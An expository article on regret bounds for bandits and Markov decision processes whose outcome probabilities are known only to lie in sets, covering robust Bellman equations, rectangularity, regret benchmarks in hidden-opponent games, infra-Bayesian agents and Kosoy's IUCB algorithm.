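# Regret bounds for bandits and Markov decision processes with set-valued models

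## Decision problems in which the probabilities are only known to lie in a set

A regret bound is a guarantee on how much reward a learning algorithm can lose over a given number of decisions, compared with a planner who knew from the start what the algorithm has to learn. Most regret bounds assume that each action has a fixed distribution of outcomes, which the learner doesn't know. A weaker assumption is that the distribution lies in a set, but could be anywhere in it and could change between decisions. A bound under this assumption has to hold however the distribution varies within the set, even in the worst case for the algorithm.

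### Bandits, Markov decision processes and regret

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit. On each of T rounds, a learner picks one of several actions, called arms, sees an outcome and receives a reward between 0 and 1. For example, a hospital robot might carry medicines from the pharmacy to a ward through either of two corridors. Each delivery is a round, each corridor is an arm, and the reward is 1 if the medicine arrives on time and 0 if it is late.

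In the classical, stochastic version of the problem, each corridor has a fixed chance of success, say 0.5 for corridor 1 and 0.6 for corridor 2, but the robot is not given these numbers. A planner who knew both would always take corridor 2 and expect 0.6T punctual deliveries in T rounds. Regret is 0.6T minus the robot's expected number of punctual deliveries. Some regret is unavoidable, since the robot has to try corridor 1 a few times to find out that it is worse. The aim is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If regret is √T, the robot loses an expected 100 punctual deliveries over the first 10,000 rounds (one per hundred rounds) and 1,000 over the first million (one per thousand).

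A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a state that changes as the learner acts. The robot now passes junctions and lifts, and what it does at one affects where it ends up next. An MDP has S states, A actions, a reward for each transition, and a probability distribution over the next state that depends only on the current state and action. In the episodic version, the learner gets T runs of H steps, each starting afresh. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation, and regret is measured by comparing the learner's total reward with T times the best policy's expected reward per run.

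An episodic MDP is formally a bandit. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, treat a whole within-episode policy as one action and the resulting trajectory as one outcome, so any definition for bandits carries over. But there can be too many policies to try one by one. With 10 states, 5 steps and 2 actions, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10¹⁵.

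### Why one distribution per action asks too much

Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is in the learner's class of models. This may well hold in a board game or a simulation. Appel and Kosoy consider it unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, because an exact Markov description of the world would need an astronomically large state space, and the world's computational complexity far exceeds the agent's.

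One example is a robot that cleans, cooks and moves objects among people. Fixed probability distributions describe its own movements and its contact with objects fairly well, but not the people, whose behaviour may also depend on their earlier dealings with the robot. In the hospital example, a nurse who got stuck behind the robot on Monday may take the other corridor on Tuesday. There is then no constant probability for corridor 2, such as 0.6, that enough data would reveal.

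One older remedy is to keep the precise models and accept an extra loss on every round, proportional to the distance between the true environment and the model class. Appel and Kosoy object that this usually requires a model that is roughly right everywhere in the state space, whereas real approximations tend to break down outside particular regions. Another older remedy is the adversarial bandit, in which the rewards may follow any pattern. Its regret bounds require either a limited number of arms or a reward that varies regularly with the arm, for instance linearly.

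Neither condition holds in the motivating example of *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025), a system that sets the timing of a city's traffic lights each day. The possible timings form a continuum, and a small change in one of them might cause a large change in traffic. But some of the drivers' behavior is stable. In a toy version, the residents of one district make a constant expected number of leisure trips, which they divide between the beach and the cinema for reasons that nobody can model, such as the weather, the films showing, or the lights themselves. Since a learner can hope to discover the total but not to predict the split, the solution is a model that fixes the total and leaves the split unspecified.

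### Credal sets and the reward they guarantee

Imprecise probability is a branch of probability theory for cases where nobody can justify a single distribution. It uses credal sets, which are closed convex sets of probability distributions. When there are only two outcomes, a credal set is equivalent to an interval. For example, the chance that a delivery through corridor 2 arrives on time lies in [0.4, 0.8]. Unlike a Bayesian prior over the unknown chance, the interval assigns no weights to the values in it, so it does not make 0.6 more likely than 0.4.

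The lower expectation of a quantity f is its smallest expected value over all distributions μ in the credal set Ψ:

E_Ψ[f] = min { E_μ[f] : μ ∈ Ψ }

Closedness ensures that the minimum exists. Assuming convexity does not change the minimum, because a mixture of two distributions never has a lower expected value than the worse of the two. The lower expectations of parts can add up to less than the lower expectation of the whole. For example, if the probability that a delivery in corridor 1 is on time lies in [0.3, 0.7], a ticket that pays 1 if the delivery is on time has lower expectation 0.3, and so does a ticket that pays 1 if it is late. These add up to 0.6, but a person who holds both tickets receives 1 for certain. Proofs that split a total reward into pieces have to allow for this difference.

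A set-valued model M assigns to each action a a credal set M(a) of outcome distributions. The literature calls whatever selects the actual distribution "nature" and often describes it as an adversary, though for Kosoy this is mainly a metaphor for features of the data source that are difficult or impossible to model. An environment is consistent with M if, after every possible history and for every action a, its outcome distribution lies in M(a). Within M(a), the distribution may change gradually or abruptly, and it may depend on everything the learner has done so far.

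Each action then has a guaranteed reward, the lower expectation of the reward r under M(a), and the maximin value of M is the largest of these guarantees:

maxₐ min { E_μ[r(a, o)] : μ ∈ M(a) }

where o stands for the outcome. In the hospital, corridor 1 pays with probability in [0.3, 0.7] and corridor 2 with probability in [0.4, 0.8]. The guarantees are 0.3 and 0.4, so the maximin value is 0.4 and the maximin choice is corridor 2. A coin toss between the corridors would guarantee only 0.35. On some days corridor 1 may really stand at 0.7 and corridor 2 at 0.4, and the maximin choice is then the wrong one in hindsight; whether a learner should answer for that depends on the benchmark one chooses for regret.

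The robot has to learn because it knows only a class of candidate models, not M itself, much as the learner in a stochastic bandit knows that each arm has some success rate but not what it is. Several candidates can be true at once. Suppose the class also contains a model that puts corridor 1's probability of reward in [0.6, 0.7] and leaves corridor 2 unchanged, and that corridor 1 always gives a reward with probability 0.65. The environment is then consistent with both M and the new model, which has a maximin value of 0.6. Appel and Kosoy note that an algorithm with low regret against every model in the class must collect, on average, about as much as the highest maximin value among the true models. So the learner need not settle for worst-case reward in a benign environment, even though the definition is cautious. The guarantee depends on how tight the candidate models are, since a model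 that allows every distribution for every action is always true but guarantees nothing.

### Robust MDPs and the robust Bellman equation

A robust MDP is an MDP in which each transition distribution is known only to lie in a set, called the transition set ("uncertainty set" or "ambiguity set" in many papers). A robust policy maximises the expected total reward under the worst member of the transition set.

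In an ordinary MDP one finds the best policy by working backwards. The value of a state with h − 1 steps behind it is the best achievable sum of the next reward and the expected value of the state after that; this recursion is the Bellman equation. The robust Bellman equation inserts a minimum:

Vₕ(s) = maxₐ min { Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + Vₕ₊₁(s′) ] : p ∈ P(s, a) }

Here P(s, a) is the set of allowed distributions over next states s′, the sum runs over s′, and the value after the last step is zero. Suppose the two corridors lead to a lift, which is free with probability in [0.3, 0.7] after corridor 1 and in [0.4, 0.8] after corridor 2. Let the continuation value be 0.9 if the lift is free and 0.5 if it is busy. In the worst case, the lift is free with the lowest allowed probability, so corridor 1 is worth 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62 and corridor 2 is worth 0.66. The robot takes corridor 2.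 Now swap the two continuation values, perhaps because a busy lift has staff in it who can help. The worst case is now the highest allowed probability of a free lift, the corridors are worth 0.62 and 0.58, and the robot takes corridor 1. The worst distribution therefore depends on the continuation values, so it can't be determined until they are known.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) sets out the theory for problems without a last step, where a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks later rewards. The same value function V then appears on both sides of the equation, multiplied by γ on the right. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess gives values that converge to the solution, and each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

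Most of this planning theory is about twenty years old. Grand-Clément traces robust MDPs back to Satia and Lave in 1973 and credits the modern form, with a separate set for each state and action, to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, independently in 2005. In 2013, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended the theory to sets that constrain all the actions in a state jointly.

### Rectangularity and the order of moves

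The recursion assumes that nature's choice at one place does not restrict its choices elsewhere. This condition is called rectangularity because, in a rectangle, the range of one coordinate does not depend on the other. A transition set is rectangular by state-action pair if nature can choose the distribution for each pair (s, a) separately. It is rectangular by state if nature can choose separately for each state, while the distributions for different actions in the same state may be linked.

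Suppose instead that a single unknown crowding level governs two junctions, and that a high level hurts the robot at one and helps it at the other. If nature must choose one level permanently, that level cannot be the worst case at both junctions. The robust Bellman equation takes the worst level at each junction separately, so the value it computes can be too low. Grand-Clément proves that, among compact convex transition sets, only those rectangular by state make the recursion correct for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors. Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one given policy can be NP-hard. The difficulty disappears if nature may choose a new level at every step after seeing the current state, because the level at one junction then no longer restricts the level at the other.

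Within a single state, the two forms of rectangularity differ in what nature knows when it moves. The old game of matching pennies shows how much can hang on this. The learner and nature each show a coin, and the learner receives 1 if the coins match and 0 if they do not. Say the learner shows heads with probability x and nature with probability p. If nature commits to p without seeing the learner's coin, the learner wins with probability

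xp + (1 − x)(1 − p)

Under the worst p, the learner's expected payoff is the smaller of x and 1 − x, so the learner does best at x = 1/2 and the value of the game is 1/2. If nature sees how the learner's coin landed before it moves, it shows the opposite face every time and the value is 0.

In terms of sets, the first game has linked distributions. When nature picks p, it gives heads a winning chance of p and tails a winning chance of 1 − p, and it cannot make both small. This set is rectangular by state. In the second game the link is gone, each action has a winning chance anywhere in [0, 1], and the set is rectangular by state-action pair. The equation displayed above, with its minimum taken action by action, belongs to that case, and there some deterministic policy is always optimal. When the set is rectangular only by state, the learner may need to randomise, and the maximum runs over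 probability distributions x on the actions:

Vₕ(s) = maxₓ min { Σₐ x(a) Σ p(s′ | a) [ r(s, a, s′) + Vₕ₊₁(s′) ] : p ∈ P(s) }

A set-valued model has a separate credal set for every action, so with heads and tails as its two actions it reproduces the game with value 0. To get the value 1/2, each bias x has to be a separate action. The credal set for x then contains the winning probabilities between x and 1 − x, and x = 1/2 again gives the best guarantee.

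Convexity also matters when the same state recurs. In the planning literature, nature usually picks its transition probabilities once and keeps them, while a consistent environment may change them at any time. If nature had to choose either p = 0 or p = 1 and keep it, the learner would know the choice after one round and win every round after that. Grand-Clément uses an example of this kind to show that the best policy may have to remember the past. If nature can choose any p in [0, 1], it can keep p = 1/2 forever, and the learner learns nothing useful. For compact convex sets that are rectangular by state, the learner's optimal value is the same whether nature commits once or chooses again at each visit.

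### Robust MDPs as zero-sum games

A robust MDP is therefore a two-player zero-sum stochastic game, a type of game with states that Shapley introduced in 1953. The learner chooses the action, and nature chooses a distribution from the transition set. If the set is rectangular by state-action pair, the players take turns. The learner chooses action a in state s, and nature then moves at the intermediate position (s, a). If the set is convex and rectangular by state, they move simultaneously.

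Grand-Clément notes that stochastic games and robust MDPs differ in what the players observe. In a stochastic game, both players ordinarily see each other's past moves and may condition on the whole history. In a robust MDP, the decision maker sees the states and its own actions but never the distribution that nature picked. This difference does not matter for discounted rewards and compact sets (which must also be convex if they are rectangular only by state), because each side then has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current position.

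That argument applies to planning, where both players know the rules. A learner that does not know the transition set would gain a lot from watching its opponent's moves, and some algorithms for learning zero-sum games rely on observing them. Appel and Kosoy regard the assumption that the learner can see these moves as unnatural for their purposes. The hospital robot, for example, finds out whether the lift was busy but not which probability of a busy lift was in force that morning.

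### Two sources of data

What a learner has to estimate depends on where its data come from. In most work on reinforcement learning with robust MDPs, as Appel and Kosoy describe it, the transition set is a ball around an ordinary MDP, called the nominal model, which generates the training data. The nominal model is usually a simulator. For example, a robot might train in a simulated hospital and then work in a real one that differs from it by a limited amount. If simulated deliveries succeed with probability 0.5 in corridor 1 and 0.6 in corridor 2, and the real probabilities may differ by up to 0.2 either way, the intervals are [0.3, 0.7] and [0.4, 0.8]. The robot can estimate the simulated probabilities by counting successes, then subtract 0.2 to get the lower bounds. It doesn't face the adversary during training, but the simulator must be accurate enough for the real hospital to lie inside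 the ball, and the robot's class of models must contain the simulator.

In the other situation, the robot learns in the real hospital, where the adversary generates the data. Averages are a poor guide because corridor 2 may succeed with probability 0.8 for a thousand deliveries and 0.4 for the next thousand, both consistent with the same model. The robot has to learn which set the adversary is choosing from, while the adversary controls which parts of that set the robot sees. Every late delivery during this learning counts towards the robot's regret.

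## What the learner's reward is compared with

The robot's regret for a late delivery depends on how much reward it could have earned instead. Researchers have used four main benchmarks for that reward, and the same run can have high regret under one and none under another.

They are easiest to compare in a hidden-opponent Markov game. This is a zero-sum game with states, where the learner and an opponent move simultaneously and the learner sees its reward and the next state but never the opponent's move. (Papers call this an "uninformed" or "unknown" Markov game.) Every episode starts in the same state s₁. In episode t, the learner commits to a policy πₜ and the opponent to a policy νₜ. Let V(π, ν) be the learner's expected total reward in an episode when the learner plays π and the opponent plays ν.

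### Four benchmarks

Hindsight regret, also called external regret, compares the learner with the best fixed policy for what the opponent actually did:

max over π of Σₜ V(π, νₜ) − Σₜ V(πₜ, νₜ)

Nash-value regret replaces the first term with T times the value of the game, which is the most a learner can guarantee against an opponent who may play anything:

T · V* − Σₜ V(πₜ, νₜ), where V* = max over π of min over ν of V(π, ν)

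Empirical Nash-value regret, which Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, lies between these two. Its benchmark W comes from a backward recursion like the robust Bellman equation, except that in each state the opponent may use only the action distributions that it really used there in one of the T episodes:

W(s) = maxₓ min { E[r + W(s′)] : ν ∈ {ν₁(s), …, ν_T(s)} }

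Here x is the learner's distribution over actions, and E is the expectation over both players' moves and the next state s′. The regret is T · W(s₁) − Σₜ V(πₜ, νₜ).

Maximin regret belongs to set-valued models. For a model M it is

T · v(M) − E[Σₜ r(aₜ, oₜ)]

where v(M) is the maximin value of M. A bound on this regret has to hold in every environment consistent with M.

*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) gives a one-step example that separates the four benchmarks. In rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, the opponent plays rock in the first half of the rounds and paper in the second. The best fixed choice is paper, which wins the first half and ties the second, for an average of 1/2. If the opponent may choose freely between rock and paper, the learner can guarantee an average of 1/3 by playing paper two thirds of the time and scissors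 one third. If the opponent may also play scissors, the learner can guarantee only 0, and if the opponent moves after seeing the learner's hand, only −1. A learner who plays uniformly at random earns 0 on average, so its regret after 1,200 rounds is 600, 400, 0 and −1,200 against the four benchmarks, in that order.

| Regret | Benchmark per round | Regret of random play |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | 1/2 | 600 |
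| Empirical Nash-value | 1/3 | 400 |
| Nash-value | 0 | 0 |
| Maximin, if nature sees the learner's hand | −1 | −1,200 |

The order is the same in every such game. W is at least V* because its minimum runs over fewer options. In each episode the opponent used one of the distributions in that minimum, so by induction back from the last step, the policy that attains W in every state would have earned at least W(s₁). The best fixed policy would have earned at least as much in total, so hindsight regret is at least as large as empirical regret. An upper bound on hindsight regret is therefore an upper bound on the others, but the converse need not hold.

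Against an opponent who never changes policy, hindsight regret and empirical Nash-value regret are equal. Otherwise they can differ greatly, because W does not depend on how often the opponent made each choice. If the opponent had played paper once and rock 1,199 times, the best fixed choice would have earned almost 1 per round, but W would still be 1/3.

Where maximin regret falls in the order depends on what counts as an action. If only the learner's individual moves count, nature in effect moves second, as in the harsher version of matching pennies. For this reason Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, call the benchmark that Appel and Kosoy use for robust MDPs weaker than their own. A bound for one benchmark does not carry over to the other. But if every randomised policy counts as a single action, the maximin value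 of the game is V* and the two regrets are equal.

### Why hindsight regret is out of reach

Hindsight regret would be the natural choice if algorithms could keep it low. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, prove that none can when the opponent is hidden. For every algorithm, there is a game in which the regret is at least of order

min { √(2ᴴ T), T }

This is linear in T until T reaches about 2ᴴ, or about a billion episodes when each has 30 steps. The game needs only two states per step, two actions for the learner and four for the opponent. The bound holds for learners with unlimited computing power and for policies that remember the whole history.

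The construction is a combination lock. At each step the learner sees a label, 0 or 1, and enters a digit, 0 or 1. A secret string X, which never changes, determines whether the correct digit at each step is the label or its opposite. In every episode the opponent also draws a new random string Y, which determines which label marks the live track at each step; the other marks the dead track. The learner starts on the live track with probability 1/2. It stays there as long as it enters the correct digits, and a single mistake moves it to the dead track for the rest of the episode. The only reward comes at the end of the episode, and it is 1 with probability 1/2 + ε on the live track and 1/2 − ε on the dead track.

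Because Y is random and hidden, both labels are equally likely at every step, on either track and after any entry. The learner therefore can't tell from the labels whether its last digit was right, and only the final reward is informative. If it follows every instruction, it gets the reward with probability 1/2, since it begins on the live track half the time. If it makes any mistake, the probability is 1/2 − ε. The learner faces a bandit with 2ᴴ arms, one for each possible X, and one arm is better than the others by ε. In a bandit with N arms, regret of order √(NT) is unavoidable for a suitable ε. Tian and colleagues obtain their bound by setting ε to the smaller of √(2ᴴ/T) and 1/4.

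The rules of a Markov game are fixed, so an opponent is needed to redraw Y. Its four moves are enough to do this. Whatever digit the learner enters, one move keeps the label and another switches it. The other two make the next label depend on the learner's digit, in opposite ways.

The best fixed policy follows X and earns 1/2 per episode. The Nash value of the game is 1/2 − ε, because a hostile opponent could put the learner on the dead track every time. Every learner, even one that enters random digits, earns at least 1/2 − ε, so regret against the Nash value is never positive in this game. Tian and colleagues use this weaker benchmark and give an algorithm whose regret against it is of order T^(2/3).

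Liu, Wang and Jin show that the difficulty remains even if the learner can watch the opponent's moves. In their construction, the opponent picks one of H fixed policies at random before each episode. The learner sees every move but doesn't know which policy was picked, and its hindsight regret is at least of order min{T, 2ᴴ}/H. The opponent's pick acts as a hidden state, and learning with hidden states can take exponentially many episodes. Liu and colleagues, in the paper on √K regret, remark that sublinear hindsight regret is well established for visible opponents. In general, this can be true only with an exponential dependence on H. The efficient algorithms for visible opponents compete with the Nash value instead.

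The learner does benefit if the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode. In that setting, Liu, Wang and Jin achieve hindsight regret of Õ(√(H⁴S²AT)) against the best policy that depends only on the current state, where S is the number of states per step and A is the number of pairs of actions. Even then, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve sublinear regret with polynomial dependence on S, A and H, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm.

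### What maximin regret promises

Appel and Kosoy cite Tian and colleagues' bound as a reason to measure regret against the maximin value. That benchmark is weak, but this matters less when the learner has a class of models, several of which may be true at once. If the learner's regret is at most R against every model in the class, and the true models have maximin values v₁, …, vₖ, then the learner's expected reward is at least T times the largest vᵢ, minus R.

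This guarantee is only as strong as that of the best single true model, even when the true models together imply more. Suppose a delivery pays 1 if it is on time, 0.5 if it is slightly late and 0 if it is very late. In one true model, the probability of "very late" is at most 0.2, which guarantees an expected reward of 0.4. In another, the probability of "slightly late" is at most 0.2, which guarantees nothing, since every delivery might be very late. Together they imply that the probability of "on time" is at least 0.6, which guarantees 0.7. Low regret against each model separately guarantees only about 0.4 per delivery, unless the class also contains the model that combines both constraints.

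A model also has to be true after every possible history. If the environment leaves the credal set on one round in a hundred, the definition gives no guarantee for that model. The learner also doesn't have to exploit a regularity that no model in the class expresses. Suppose the class contains only the hospital model with intervals [0.3, 0.7] and [0.4, 0.8], and the true values are 0.7 for corridor 1 and 0.4 for corridor 2 every day. A robot that always takes corridor 2 has no maximin regret, but its hindsight regret grows by 0.3 per delivery. With a richer class, the robot would have to do better, but it would also have more models to tell apart, and R would usually be larger.

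### Regret without learning, and regret in robust value

Planners use the word for something else. A planner who has a set of possible MDPs but no data can look for the policy π that minimises

max over M of [V*(M) − V(M, π)]

where V*(M) is the best achievable value in M. This is minimax regret. T does not appear, because nobody is learning; the difference is the price of having to choose a policy before knowing M. Minimax regret and maximin value can recommend different policies. In the hospital, the maximin choice is always corridor 2. A robot that does this can fall short by 0.3, when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. If it takes corridor 1 with probability 3/8, its shortfall is never more than 0.1875, though its guaranteed reward drops from 0.4 to 0.3625.

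Two papers from August 2026 ask how much a planner gains by preparing several policies. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) consider a rescue team that trains for several possible layouts of a disaster area and surveys the site just before it sets out. With k prepared policies, the team minimises

max over M of minᵢ [V*(M) − V(M, πᵢ)]

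The problem is NP-hard even for k = 1, at least for the deterministic, memoryless policies that the paper allows. On the paper's benchmarks, going from one policy to two always reduced regret the most, often to close to zero.

Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, allow infinitely many MDPs. In their example, an actuator slips by an unknown amount p between 0 and 1. If the planner sets the calibration to c, the actuator succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². A single setting of c = 1/2 has a worst-case regret of 1/4, the three settings 0, 1/2 and 1 reduce it to 1/16, and five evenly spaced settings reduce it to 1/64. These figures assume that the system always uses the best available setting for the true p. After deployment, the system has to find that setting by trial and error, which causes the kind of loss that a learner's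 regret measures. Engelen and colleagues evaluate this loss separately.

Rectangularity makes robust values easy to compute, but it helps much less with regret. Regret is the difference between two policies' values under the same transition probabilities, so one cannot choose the worst case for each policy separately. Engelen and colleagues prove that checking whether a given set of policies meets a regret limit is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities holds for all real numbers, even when the transition set is rectangular by state-action pair.

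A third usage belongs to learning from a nominal model. Let V_rob(π) be the expected reward of π under the worst member of the transition set. The regret is then

Σₜ [max over π of V_rob(π) − V_rob(πₜ)]

This formula does not include the rewards collected in training. A robot that delivers everything on time in the simulator can have high regret if its route would fail in a slightly different hospital, and a late delivery in the simulator does not in itself increase regret.

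### The price of worst-case evaluation

Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory that uses sets of probability distributions where a Bayesian uses a single one, and ranks policies by their lower expectation. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a first working infra-Bayesian agent for problems without states. They measured its regret against the best policy for the true environment, which is a stricter standard than the maximin value.

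In one test, Aryal and colleagues use two arms with success probabilities in [0.3, 0.7] and [0.4, 0.8], the same intervals as for the hospital corridors. An unknown mechanism chooses the probabilities anew before each pull. The robust agent always pulls arm 2 and loses at most 0.3 per pull compared with the better arm. The Bayesian agents are each certain that the probabilities lie at one particular corner of the permitted region, and one that settles on arm 1 can lose 0.5 per pull. Neither kind of agent learns anything in this test. The result is only weak evidence against Bayesian methods in general, since a uniform prior over the region would also choose arm 2, as Aryal and colleagues point out. But it does show that the intervals alone do not determine which arm a Bayesian agent chooses.

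Another experiment, the trap bandit, does involve learning. One arm succeeds with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm is a trap that occasionally pays −1000. The robust agent assigns a probability to each arm being the 0.7 arm, but none to the world being risky. The experiment compares it with greedy Bayesian agents, which start with a definite probability that the world is risky and always pull the arm with the highest expected reward.

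| Chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Robust | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Robust | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.015 | 0.40 |

In mostly risky worlds, the robust agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior and exactly as well as one with the correct prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian.

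The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls in which the trap has a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. With those numbers, pulling the better arm gains 0.4 per pull in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. A Bayesian who knows which arm is better will avoid it once the probability of a risky world exceeds 4%. The prior of 1% is below this threshold, but a less mistaken prior, such as 10% or 50%, would have made the Bayesian about as cautious as the robust agent.

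The median regret of 39.6 in mostly safe worlds corresponds to 99 pulls of the arm with the lower reward. The robust agent quickly learns which arm has the higher reward, then avoids it because it might be the trap. The agent never discovers that the world is safe, since it could only learn this by pulling the arm it avoids. Its regret therefore grows by 0.4 per pull, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that it is still linear.

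A different choice of models would change this behaviour. The agent treats "safe or risky" as a single hypothesis, which guarantees only 0.3 per pull, the reward of the poorer arm. If "safe" were a separate model in a class like Appel and Kosoy's, an algorithm with low regret against it would have to earn close to 0.7 per pull whenever the world was safe. It would therefore have to keep pulling the suspect arm, and in a risky world the first catastrophe would take on the order of a hundred pulls to occur.

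## Robust linear bandits solved by optimism over a confidence set

When a learner has only a few arms, standard algorithms for adversarial bandits are enough for low maximin regret. They keep hindsight regret to order √(AT) for A arms, and maximin regret is no larger. This approach fails when there are too many arms to try, as with the 2ᴴ possible strings of the combination lock. The learner then needs a class of models in which data about one arm give information about the others. Kosoy studies one such class, imprecise linear bandits, which generalise ordinary linear bandits. In an ordinary linear bandit, an arm's expected reward is a linear function of its known features, with unknown coefficients.

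### Timing a city's traffic lights

The toy city in Kosoy's traffic-light problem has three roads. One leads from a residential district to the beach, one leads from the district to the cinema, and the third crosses both. An arm consists of four numbers, the lengths of the green and red phases at each of the two crossings. The outcome of a day is the number of trips on each road, and the reward is minus the drivers' total waiting time. At one light, the average wait is

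red² / (2 (red + green))

because a driver meets a red light with probability red / (red + green) and then waits for half the red phase on average. With 40 seconds of red and 20 of green, this comes to about 13 seconds.

The model has two unknown constants, the expected total number of leisure trips and the expected number of trips on the third road. It doesn't specify how the leisure trips split between beach and cinema, and in the worst case all the leisure drivers take the road with the longer wait. A planner who knew both constants could therefore use the same timings at both crossings, so that the split doesn't matter, and then balance the leisure drivers' waits against those on the third road. The learner has to infer the constants from the daily counts.

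Stochastic bandit theory does not apply because the split is unpredictable. Adversarial bandit theory does not apply either, since drivers might switch from the beach to the cinema once a red phase exceeds some threshold, which would make the reward jump. The credal set is much better behaved than the reward, because the expected total of leisure trips is the same for all timings. Kosoy proves that this is enough for Õ(√T) regret.

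### Four assumptions

The general result rests on four assumptions. The first is that a credal set restricts only the expected outcome. In the traffic example, a hypothesis fixes the average number of trips but not how much that number varies from day to day. Adding coordinates to the outcome makes this assumption less restrictive. If the variance of the reward matters, for instance, the outcome can include the square of the reward.

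The second assumption is that the restrictions are linear equations. A hypothesis can be that beach trips plus cinema trips average 0.6, but not that they average at most 0.6.

The third condition is that the reward is a convex function of the outcome and changes no faster than the outcome does (in a suitable unit of distance). With finitely many outcomes and rewards between −1 and 1, the expected reward always meets this condition. The reward may still change rapidly with the arm.

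The fourth assumption links the hypotheses to one another. A vector θ with D_Z coordinates describes each hypothesis, and the equations have the form

F(x, θ, y) = 0

where x is the arm and y the expected outcome. The function F is known, linear in θ and linear in y, but it can depend on x in any continuous way. D_W is the number of equations. An ordinary linear bandit has a single equation, which sets the expected reward equal to x · θ.

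The second assumption explains why the learner usually needs to see more than its reward. If the outcome is a number between 0 and 1, a linear equation either determines its expected value or does not restrict it at all, so the hospital model, with its intervals [0.3, 0.7] and [0.4, 0.8], doesn't satisfy the assumption. Kosoy reports that simple models with inequalities on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds.

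With richer feedback, an equation can produce the same interval. Suppose the robot sees whether each delivery is on time, slightly late or very late, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 as before. The hypothesis for corridor 2 is that exactly 20% of deliveries are very late on average. The other 80% can be split in any way between "on time" and "slightly late", so the expected reward lies anywhere in [0.4, 0.8]. The robot can test this hypothesis by counting very late deliveries, because nature cannot keep their fraction away from 20% for long without violating the equation.

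### The algorithm

Kosoy's algorithm is called IUCB, for "imprecise upper confidence bound". It maintains a confidence set, which contains the hypotheses that the data have not yet ruled out, and initially this is the whole class. It then repeats the following cycle:

1. Among the surviving hypotheses, find the one with the highest maximin value.
2. Take the best arm for that hypothesis again and again, and keep an average ȳ of the outcomes in this cycle.
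3. After each round, compute the misfit of every surviving θ, which is its distance from the nearest parameter vector whose equations ȳ satisfies exactly. Stop after τ rounds if the largest misfit is at least 2(D_Z + 1)η/√τ.
4. Discard every hypothesis with a misfit above η/√τ.

The user sets η in advance to allow for chance, and it grows slowly with T. The stopping rule ensures that every cut reduces the largest misfit by a factor of at least 2(D_Z + 1).

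In the hospital, let p₁ and p₂ be the long-run shares of very late deliveries in the two corridors, with true values of 0.4 and 0.2. A corridor with share p guarantees a reward of (1 − p)/2, so the true guarantees are 0.3 and 0.4. At first every pair (p₁, p₂) is possible, and the most optimistic is (0, 0), under which either corridor guarantees 0.5. Suppose the robot tries corridor 1. About 40% of deliveries arrive very late, so it discards all values of p₁ far from 0.4. The most optimistic remaining pair has p₂ = 0, so the robot switches to corridor 2 and learns that p₂ is near 0.2. Once the remaining ranges are narrow enough, corridor 2 has the higher guarantee under every remaining pair, and the robot stays there. Nature can vary the proportion of slightly late deliveries throughout, and the robot never tries to predict it.

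Optimism works here for much the same reason as in a stochastic bandit. As long as the true hypothesis remains in the confidence set, the most optimistic hypothesis in the set has a maximin value at least as high as the true one. If the average outcome is compatible with the optimistic hypothesis, the learner's average reward is at least that hypothesis's maximin value, so the learner has no regret. If it is not compatible, evidence against the hypothesis accumulates with every round until the learner can shrink the confidence set.

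### Two geometric parameters

The regret bound depends on R and the sine, which measure how strongly errors in the data translate into errors in the hypothesis and in the reward.

R is a generalised condition number. When there is only one equation, n · y = 0, where the coefficient vector n depends on the arm and the hypothesis, R is the length of the longest such vector divided by the length of the shortest. Multiplying an equation by a constant can change R without changing any prediction, so one should choose the scaling that minimises R.

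Kosoy's 2024 master's thesis contains an example with a large R. The outcomes are the points y of a disc of radius 1, and the reward is minus the horizontal coordinate of y. Arms are unit vectors x that point roughly upwards, hypotheses are unit vectors θ that point roughly to the right, and the equation is

[θ + λ (x · θ) x] · y = 0

This is a line through the centre of the disc, and R is at most λ + 1. If x is perpendicular to θ, the line is nearly vertical, so nature can't move y far to the right and the arm is good. If the angle is off by ε, the line turns by an angle φ with tan φ = (1 + λ) tan ε. For λ = 1000, an error of 1° turns the line by 87°, and nature can then push the reward close to −1. Playing such an arm shows the learner that it is bad but gives little information about where the good arm lies, because two hypotheses for which the error is 1° and 10° predict lines that differ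 by only 3°.

The second parameter, the sine, compares two distances. Take a point p that satisfies the equations but lies outside the outcome space, and compute

(distance from p to the outcome space) / (distance from p to the nearest possible outcome that satisfies the equations)

The sine σ is the smallest value of this ratio over all such points, arms and hypotheses. For a disc and a line, σ is the sine of the angle at which the line crosses the circle. A line through the centre has σ = 1, a line at distance 0.6 from the centre has σ = 0.8, and a tangent has σ = 0.

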